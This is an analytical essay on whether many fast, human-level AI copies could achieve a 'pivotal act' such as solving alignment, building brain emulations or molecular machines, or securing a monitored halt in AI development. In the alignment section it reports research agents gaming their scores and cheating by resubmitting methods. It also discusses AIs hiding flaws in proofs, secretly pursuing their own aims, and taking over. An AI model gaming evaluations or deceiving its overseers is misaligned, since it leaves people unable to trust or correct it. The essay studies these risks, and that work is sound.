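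Extra thinking may make up for some lack of research taste. In one variant, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while each experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It then needed about 28% less computing for the same result, although the confidence interval for that reduction includes zero, and the total cost was 53% higher. Its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of Opus 5.5, which was cheaper to run. If a low ceiling on AI capability meant the owner couldn't wait for a better model, the extra thinking might be worth paying for.

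The tests leave out the choice of problem, which may be the most valuable part of taste, and they provide a quick and reliable score for every attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' results fell by roughly half, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. They also had an AI check 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas. None of these, and none of the human experts' submissions, contained a major component that was new to the literature. The models and the experts both did well by combining and adapting known methods, so the comparison gives little evidence about which is more likely to find a completely new one.

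Even if the copies' research taste could not exceed the best human's, their owner would still have a large advantage. In the AI Futures Model, the best human's taste is 3.7, but the average in a human laboratory is about 1.1 because very few researchers come near the top. If every copy had a taste of 3.7, the laboratory would learn about 3.4 times as much from the same experiments, before counting any gain from speed or numbers. Opus 5.5 may not be at that level yet. It beat the best of about three experts on each task, but those experts may not be among the best in the world.

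However, the ceiling would rule out the model's final stage, in which AIs with better taste than any human use it to develop AIs with even better taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate of improvement into the model, the share of simulations in which taste alone kept accelerating progress rose from 51% to 88%. The model's developers expect taste to be the main driver of any intelligence explosion, so a low ceiling would remove most of what they think better minds would contribute.

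### What thinking time buys in chess

The comparison is cleaner in chess, because players have numerical ratings and an experimenter can change a program's thinking time and nothing else. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score about 64%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%.

In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess computer Belle, estimated that each doubling of a machine's speed added about 100 points to its rating. Later programs gained less and less as they searched further. In one experiment, the 2013 program Houdini 3 played against versions of itself that examined half as many positions per move.

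| Positions examined per move | Rating gain from the doubling |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 1 million to 2 million | 93 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 |

Doubling a program's search 11 times, to about 2,000 times the original amount, gained it 1,920 Elo points, although matches between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate the gain. Blass writes in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that the best programs now gain almost nothing from a further doubling, and guesses that they would gain more if the rules didn't allow draws.

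Searching in parallel is less useful than searching faster. Kaufman (2021), in *SMP SF Formula*, guesses that eight parallel threads are worth one thread running about five times as long, because the threads repeat some of each other's work. That corresponds to a λ of 0.77, higher than most estimates for human researchers.

A better program can be worth far more than either. In 1997, IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. By one estimate, Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, could have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994. On a typical machine of that period, it would have examined about 6,000 positions a second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue. Better judgement about which positions to examine, and how good they were, would have made up for searching roughly 30,000 times more slowly. Genewein and colleagues expect the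 same in most fields. They note that brute-force search fails on nearly all realistic problems, including chess, and that progress usually comes from searching more efficiently.

A large group of human programmers built the chess engine Stockfish by testing one small change after another. It plays far better than any of them, and none of them had to be a genius. Human-level AI copies could build superhuman tools for other narrow tasks in the same way, wherever they had a test as clear as winning a game.

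There is less evidence about human thinking time. In the forum thread *chess*, dfan (2016) says computer analysis suggests that players lose about 250 points of strength in rapid games and about 600 in blitz. At the 2018 world championship, rapid games allowed a quarter of the usual thinking time. If that ratio is typical, doubling the time adds about 125 points, and a master rated 2,300 would need about 20 times as long as a champion rated 2,850 to play equally well.

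That estimate is probably too low, because each doubling would gain less than the one before, and the master might stop improving well short of 2,850. In three samples of blitz tournaments, players' results with less than 5% of the normal time accounted for up to 81% of the variation in their ratings. Strong players evidently see much of what matters almost at once, and some hardly seem to need the extra time. *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) concludes that Magnus Carlsen plausibly played better in the rapid tiebreak of that year's world championship than in its 12 slow games.

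### Kasparov against the World

In 1999, Kasparov played a game against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. Each side had about a day per move. Four young players, all much weaker than Kasparov, recommended moves, which anyone could discuss on a public forum. One of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, suggested a new idea on the tenth move that made the game unusually complicated, and she later coordinated much of the analysis. The game lasted four months, and Kasparov won in 62 moves.

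Most of the voters would have lost quickly to Kasparov on their own, so working together improved their play. The team still lost, but one loss is weak evidence that it was the weaker side, since equally strong players often lose to each other. The team also discussed its plans where Kasparov could read them, which a group of AI copies could avoid.

The game also isn't a good measure of what 50,000 minds are worth, because many voters followed Krush's recommendations and a much smaller group did the serious analysis. The copies in a pivotal act would have a similar choice between voting and following a few good analysts. Since identical copies would all be equally good analysts, most of the benefit would have to come from examining different options.

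### Thoughts that no crowd could reach

In chess, the weaker player can see all the legal moves, but a pivotal act might depend on an idea that would never occur to any human-level mind. People who think such ideas exist often point to chimpanzees, since no number of them could design a rocket. If some better mind is as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees, a billion human-level copies could not come up with such an idea either.

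The comparison with chimpanzees shows that numbers can't always make up for ability, but it doesn't show that there is another such gap above humans. Unlike chimpanzees, people can follow written instructions of any length and leave unfinished work for others to continue. Human abilities have also grown enormously without a comparable change in the brain. Fifty thousand years ago, an observer might have thought rockets were as far beyond humans as beyond chimpanzees. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the recent growth to specialisation and to culture, meaning the books, tools and methods that each generation passes on. They remark that Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food.

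The opposing argument is that a patient person with enough paper could work through a better mind's program by hand. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 needs at least 100 billion operations to produce one token. Someone doing one operation every ten seconds would take more than 30,000 years, though the whole human population could do it in about two minutes if it divided the work perfectly. People make too many mistakes to do this reliably in one pass, but they could repeat each step and compare the answers.

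This proves that ordinary minds could carry out a better mind's thinking without understanding it, but only if somebody gave them the program, which nobody could write if AI capability were capped near human level.

The copies could instead search for the idea itself, but they would have to know roughly where to look, and adding more copies doesn't provide that knowledge. Trying every possibility is as hopeless as it was for the settings of Trammell's model. An idea that takes only 1,000 bits to write down, about the length of one short sentence, is one of 2^1,000 possibilities, and dividing those among 11 million copies leaves each with about 2^977 to try.

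Even when ordinary minds can solve a problem, one good idea may be worth more than any fixed number of them. A simple way to sort a list is to compare every item with every other, which takes up to a trillion steps for a million items. A better method takes about 20 million steps, so one worker who knows it could outpace 50,000 who don't. For a billion items, that worker could outpace more than 30 million. The number of workers needed to match the idea grows with the size of the problem, so no single ratio of ordinary minds to better ones can be right.

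However, John von Neumann found a sorting method of this kind in 1945, and any competent programmer can now use it. Lacking such an idea holds a group back only until one member thinks of it. Copies as able as von Neumann would probably think of it, but copies of an average programmer might never do so.

Groups are good at handling ideas that are out of reach only because they are too large for one mind. Genewein and colleagues compare a group of AIs to a research institution, which can solve problems that span more fields than any one person could master. A group could divide up material that is too long for a single model to read at once. An AI chief executive might also talk to every worker directly, so the group would need fewer layers of managers. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a group's ability might grow faster than its size, but note that today's AI groups gain mainly from working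 in parallel and seldom from real specialisation.

A thought is harder to divide among several minds when its parts make sense only together. If a plan depends on a detail of chip manufacturing and a detail of international law, two specialists might each know one and never think to mention it. Copies have an advantage because each would know a fair amount about both subjects, but a copy that read only another's summary might still miss the connection.

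The copies may fail to reach an idea because it needs a concept that none of them has. If AIs can only recombine concepts that people have already formed, a limit called the abstraction barrier, then every copy would be equally affected. Genewein and colleagues think that overcoming this barrier would require forming concepts from raw observations and testing them against the physical world. Humanity took millennia to do this, and fast copies would still have to wait for the experiments.

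Nobody can give an example of an idea beyond all human-level minds, because anyone who could explain it would have understood it. Better evidence that such ideas exist would be an AI result that worked but that experts still couldn't follow after years of study. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't qualify, since two mathematicians, who also used AI, were already pursuing a similar method.

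## Candidate pivotal acts, step by step

Whether human-level minds would get stuck for lack of an idea depends on which pivotal act they attempt. People have suggested at least four quite different ones: solving the alignment problem, creating whole brain emulations, building molecular machines, and getting governments to agree to a monitored halt in AI development. All four involve a great deal of work that many fast copies could share, but also steps that would have to wait for an idea, an experiment, manufacturing or a legislature's decision.

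### Solving alignment

In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested using AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can, a pivotal act that consists almost entirely of thinking. Yudkowsky replied that this would be an extremely dangerous way to use an AI, because it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He considers both more dangerous than designing tiny machines. He said that anyone who could trust an AI with that work should first attempt a pivotal act that required less trust.

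Ngo thought the work might be safer than it sounds, because the AI would only be solving intellectual problems. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its makers call the task. He worries about a powerful mind studying a subject in which dangerous plans become easy to find once the mind understands it. Ngo still expected that AIs across a wide range of ability could help with alignment but wouldn't yet decide to take over. He thinks humans want power mainly because of how they evolved, and AIs would have a different history.

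Human-level minds may still be able to solve alignment, and one reader of Yudkowsky's 2022 essay argued that they probably could. The reader imagined a language model that could do as much as ten mathematicians of the caliber of Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, would in 20 years. It would write a textbook on alignment, and today's experts would check it. The reader thought that hiding a deliberate flaw in the proofs would be much harder for the model than writing good ones, because people evolved to resist deception but not to do mathematics. The operators could also have the model write several textbooks, erasing its memory before each one, and compare them. The separate runs couldn't communicate, so they would struggle to plant the same flaw.

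Others were less hopeful. One replied that proving difficult theorems is the smaller part of the work, since somebody first has to work out what a trustworthy agent would be, and an AI that can do this has to understand agents and deception. Another pointed out that the textbook must describe an AI that nobody can hack, so its author has to think like an excellent attacker. The first reader answered that people can be brilliant at security without being good at deceiving others.

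Ten people working for 20 years do 200 person-years of work. If the work could be divided perfectly, 11 million copies at human speed could do it in about ten minutes. But a textbook in which each chapter depends on the last might take most of the 20 years at human speed, however many authors it had. Ten copies running at 14 times human speed, about the most a Blackwell rack can reach with long reasoning, would need 17 months. At 50 times human speed, they would need less than five months. The proposal therefore depends on serial speed and on having a model as good as Tao, and hardly at all on the number of copies.

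AI already does some alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to find ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, much as people may have to supervise AIs more capable than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They did better when the researchers gave each one a different starting direction, because agents left to choose their own soon converged on a few ideas. However, when the researchers tried one of the best methods on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

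In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten known alignment faults, including deception and flattery. For seven of the faults, they also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, since the humans couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. But giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, which suggests they didn't need much guidance on problems like these.

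In both projects, people had already decided what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes experiments in which agents had to create the tests themselves, and human researchers still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) groups designing such tests with conceptual research, which is harder to automate because it has no reliable measure of progress. He thinks anyone who could automate conceptual research well would be approximately done.

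Agents also look for ways to score well without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues' agents found that the most common answer to a mathematics question was often the correct one, so they could do well on that part of the test without learning anything from the weaker model. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded them. In some, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Copies could check each other for this, but *Aligning Autoresearch* reports that current agents aren't good enough at finding such tricks.

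Checking the final answer may be harder than finding it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a laboratory eventually has to estimate how likely its next AI is to be secretly pursuing aims of its own. The laboratory can't safely test this by putting the AI where it could do serious harm, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how strong that evidence is.

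More copies don't necessarily make the judgement more reliable, because they can't correct a mistake they all share. Bowkis and colleagues expect studies by AI agents to share more assumptions than studies by people. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file and so reveal the test's purpose to the AI being tested. Later experiments expose most mistakes of judgement in physics, but in alignment a laboratory might release a dangerous AI before anyone found the mistake.

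Limiting the AIs' intelligence would make checking them somewhat easier. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a series of increasingly capable AIs, each helping to check the next, until no human can follow the arguments. If the series stopped near human level, experts could follow any single argument, though there might be far too many to read.

Even a correct solution wouldn't be a pivotal act until other developers used it. A careless laboratory could ignore it, or leave out the parts that made its AI slower or more expensive. So either the solution has to slow the AI so little and add so little expense that nobody has a reason to refuse it, or someone has to enforce its use.

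### Creating whole brain emulations

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written dialogue, presents uploading as a way to run alignment researchers faster and be surer of their aims than of a language model's. Fast uploads would probably have enough power for a pivotal act, so the plan depends on whether human-level copies could create them in time. The copies would need to scan a brain, trace its wiring from the images, work out how its cells behave, and find computers that can run the upload.

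Scanning is limited mostly by physical resources. Researchers have to preserve the brain, cut it up and photograph it in enough detail to see every connection between neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning a human brain would take about 190,000 microscope-years with today's electron microscopes. Expansion microscopy, in which a gel swells the tissue so that cheaper light microscopes can resolve it, might reduce this to 16,000 if engineers can combine the fastest optics with the best tissue preparation. Finishing in one year would then take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000–2,000 laboratory workers, and finishing in three months would take about four times as many of each. The chemical treatment takes several weeks regardless of the number of microscopes or workers.

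Mapping a brain is mostly labour. Software traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its errors. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nervous system, the largest brain map so far. The map covers 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections and took ten years to make, as Darth Sahara reported in *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026) for the Russian technology site iXBT. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons.

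Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimates that manually correcting the map of a mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years. According to E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping tools, correction makes up more than 95% of a project's cost. This work is close to ideal for copies because it is done on a computer and splits into millions of pieces. Eleven million copies at human speed could do 100,000 person-years of it in a little over three days.

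A human brain would take the copies much longer. Experts spent about 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected in a cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, the whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or about 27,000 hours for each of 11 million copies, which is at least three years. The copies would do better to improve the software first, which people are already doing. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a 2023 estimate of $7–21 billion for correcting a mouse map, on top of $200–300 million for the images. He now thinks that new methods could complete the whole map for $100 million in about five years. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project to spread the technology more widely by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome.

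A map isn't enough, however. Scientists mapped the complete wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, about 300 neurons, nearly 40 years ago, but nobody has produced a faithful emulation of it. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), it is still unresolved which biological details an emulation needs. These might include particular proteins, hormones, or the other cells that surround the neurons.

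The most uncertain part is how connections between neurons change over hours and days, since an emulation that gets this wrong couldn't learn as the original person did. The rest might be routine once the team knew the rules for these changes, but the copies couldn't find those rules by thought alone. They would need measurements of how neurons change, and the best microscopes destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same connection twice in full detail. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. Growing the neurons would take at least several months, whatever the budget. Schons also thinks the central difficulty is a lack of data.

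A cautious team would try the whole process on a mouse first. Scanning destroys the brain, so the team couldn't scan it again if they later found that they had failed to record an important protein. The same post estimates that even if a superintelligence did all the thinking, the work would take about six months at the very optimistic end and more likely over 12. Human-level copies would face the same physical steps and would probably make more mistakes.

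The next step is to run the emulation. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion highly simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs, at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain. A more realistic emulation running in real time would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, mainly to hold the state of all its connections in memory. At 20,000 H100s per person, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could run 85 people at ordinary speed. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, running Arbital's 50 researchers at 10,000 times human speed would need about ten billion H100s, more than 600 times the world's supply at that time.

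An AI copy is far cheaper to run than an upload and could be just as able if the ceiling on capability is low. An owner who already had trustworthy copies would therefore gain very little by creating uploads, while one without them would have to rely on untrusted copies to help build the uploads.

### Building molecular machines

Yudkowsky's usual example of what a superhuman engineer could do is building machines from individual molecules. In his essay on MIRI's website, the AI designs molecules that assemble themselves into a microscopic factory, which builds more capable machines. He treats this as a lower bound, since a better mind might find something easier. A group that used such machines for a pivotal act would have to design the parts, make and test them, and keep the machines working despite people who wanted to stop them.

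The laws that govern molecules are well known, so in principle a designer could calculate whether a part would work before making it. But exact calculations quickly become too large for any computer, so designers use approximations that are sometimes wrong. People therefore disagree about how much of the experimenting a designer could replace with thought.

Yudkowsky thinks a good enough mind could replace most laboratory experimentation. He recalls that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how a protein folds without a planet-sized computer. That objection became rare after AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, predicted protein structures well enough. He also argues that a better mind needs less evidence. A test with two possible results can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so choosing among a million designs takes at least 20 tests. If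 the designer picked the tests well enough, a laboratory could run all 20 at once.

On the other side, Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* takes the danger from AI seriously but leaves nanotechnology out of its scenarios, because nanomachines may run into physical limits that people haven't thought about enough. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued for such limits in 2001, objecting that no tool could be small enough to place single atoms exactly and that atoms would stick to it. Eric Drexler, who wrote the most detailed case for molecular machines, replied that living cells already build proteins with molecular machinery. A 2006 review by the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such manufacturing would be, and recommended experiments to find out.

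AlphaFold supports both sides. It replaced much laboratory work, but it learned from about 170,000 protein structures measured over roughly 50 years. No comparable collection exists for machines that nobody has built. Yudkowsky himself says it would be too expensive to learn to build nanotechnology through a million failed attempts, so the designer would have to transfer its skill from other subjects.

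Whether the copies could meet a deadline depends on how many rounds of testing the design needs. If each round takes a month, six rounds take at least six months and 60 take at least five years. Fast copies could run a huge number of simulations between rounds and use every result. But if their intelligence is capped at human level, they would learn no more from each result than an excellent human scientist could, so they would lack the advantage Yudkowsky relies on. That makes molecular machines the least promising of the four candidates for human-level copies.

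Even working machines might not be enough to complete the pivotal act. One critic expects that if the machines were built to destroy GPUs, people would find ways around their definition of a GPU. The group would then have to keep updating the definition while its opponents kept designing new chips.

### A monitored halt

The same critic thought that any real pivotal act would require its makers to become a kind of world government. A halt agreed between existing governments would avoid that, but Yudkowsky writes that it would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere.

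Governments would first need to verify where the advanced chips are and what they are doing, without exposing every secret on them. Designing secure monitoring devices and inspection software is mostly engineering, so copies could produce many designs and check each other's for flaws. But factories would have to make the devices, and technicians would have to install them on millions of chips. Software research is harder to monitor because a few people can do it without a large data centre. If algorithms kept improving in secret, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites.

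The second part is persuasion. Human-level copies could by definition argue for a halt as well as a skilled human campaigner working online. Labour would limit them only briefly, since eleven million copies, each holding 23 half-hour conversations, could reach 250 million adults in about 12 hours. But those adults would have to agree to talk, and people who oppose a halt could send copies of their own. Even winning over the public might not be enough, because a government also has to consider its army, its companies and its rivals.

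The last part is ratification. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests took effect 11 weeks after negotiators agreed on the text, and the final talks had lasted less than two weeks. But governments had been negotiating a ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had since frightened their leaders. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years from signature to taking effect. The 1996 comprehensive test ban has never taken effect because several states that must ratify it haven't done so.

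Thinking faster doesn't remove the reasons institutions are slow. Ministers and legislators read at human speed. Laws fix the order in which committees meet and parliaments vote, partly so that opponents have time to object. Each government will want its own experts to take apart the other side's monitoring devices, and may want to see some inspections before it gives anything up. Copies could draft the treaty in every language overnight and answer each objection within minutes, but for the whole process to go much faster, governments would have to let AI advisers decide for them, which requires more trust than the treaty itself.

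The 1963 treaty suggests that the leaders of the few countries with most of the chips could agree on a halt within months if they already wanted one, but they might not agree even in two years if they didn't.

### The Manhattan Project as a check

The US atomic bomb project in the Second World War offers a way to test this method of dividing a plan into steps. Its spending suggests that insight was not the main constraint, although people remember the project as a triumph of brilliant physicists. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history, *The New World* (1962), puts the cost to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. About 90% went on plants and materials for producing uranium and plutonium. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, cost $74 million, and other research cost $70 million, together less than 8% of the total.

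The Manhattan Project's staff divided in much the same way. According to the US Army's official history, the project employed about 129,000 people at its peak in June 1944, including about 84,500 construction workers and 40,500 plant operators.

How the money was divided doesn't show how the time was divided, because a few scientists can hold up thousands of builders. But the dates support the same conclusion. The Army set up the project in August 1942 and tested the first bomb in July 1945, 35 months later. Construction of the first large reactor began in October 1943, and its first plutonium reached Los Alamos 16 months after that. Even with complete designs in August 1942, the builders would still have needed well over a year, so unlimited thinking would have made the project perhaps twice as fast.

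It could also have made the project cheaper. Nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would work best, so the project spent about $1 billion on plants for three methods. Better knowledge might have made at least one of the plants unnecessary. But some of the knowledge the project needed came only from its plants. In 1944, measurements on the first plutonium from a reactor showed that one of the planned bomb designs wouldn't work with it. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of this problem the year before, but nobody could tell how serious it was until a reactor had produced a sample.

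The method therefore gives roughly the right answer for the Manhattan Project if the planning starts in 1942. By then, the project could build on the work of chemists in Berlin who had split uranium atoms in 1938 without looking for a weapon. A team planning in 1935 would not have known to include nuclear fission as a step.

### A worked example

We can combine the formulas for adding workers and for waiting to analyze a single candidate. Suppose 500 human researchers could solve alignment in 30 years, with 27 years spent thinking and three spent waiting for 12 rounds of large experiments. Each round takes three months and depends on the one before. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

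A company with OpenAI's chips could run about 600,000 copies at ten times human speed. Suppose that the project can use at most 100,000 of them at once, and that λ is 0.4. Then:

speed-up of thinking = 10 × (100,000 ÷ 500)^0.4 ≈ 83

total time = (27 years ÷ 83) + 3 years ≈ 3.3 years

The copies finish 27 years of thinking in about four months, but the project still misses a two-year deadline because of the experiments. If the company found a way to use all 600,000 copies, it would save only two months out of 40. A λ of 0.55 with the original 100,000 copies would save about the same amount of time.

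Running fewer rounds of experiments saves much more time. With six rounds instead of 12, the project would take 22 months, which meets the two-year deadline. The company could meet a six-month deadline only if it ran a single round and λ were 0.55, in which case the whole project would take a little under five months. If λ were 0.4, a project with one round would take about seven months. Meeting either deadline depends mostly on whether the copies can learn in one to six rounds what people would have learned in 12.

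The deadline depends on what rivals are doing. A rival two years behind at human pace may also get fast copies. If it spends a tenth of that time waiting and its thinking speeds up by the same factor of 83, it would need less than three months instead of 24. A careless rival may wait even less, since it can skip the experiments that test whether its AI is safe. Of the four candidates, a halt that already covers the rivals would be affected least.

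### Limiting inputs compared

The table lists the main limiting input for each step, although in several steps that input changes partway through. The last column lists what would still delay a team with plenty of fast human-level copies.

| Candidate | Step | Limiting input | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving alignment | Fixing known, measurable faults | Labour | Computing for experiments |
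| | Deciding what to measure | Insight | No reliable sign of progress |
| | Judging whether an AI is safe | Insight | Mistakes that all the copies share |
| | Getting other developers to use the solution | Time | Developers who refuse |
| Whole brain emulation | Scanning a brain | Physical resources | Thousands of microscopes and weeks of chemistry |
| | Mapping its connections | Labour | Storage and computing |
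| | Understanding what to model | Insight | Months of measurements on living cells |
| | Running the emulation fast | Physical resources | Far more chips than exist |
| Molecular machines | Designing the parts | Insight | Approximations that may be wrong |
| | Making and testing them | Time | An unknown number of rounds |
| | Preventing people from evading them | Labour | Opponents with copies of their own |
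| Monitored halt | Designing verification technology | Labour | Tests by governments that distrust each other |
| | Installing it | Physical resources | Manufacturing and access to every site |
| | Persuading the public and governments | Time | People who won't listen or have reasons to refuse |
| | Ratifying the agreement | Time | Legal procedures and elections |
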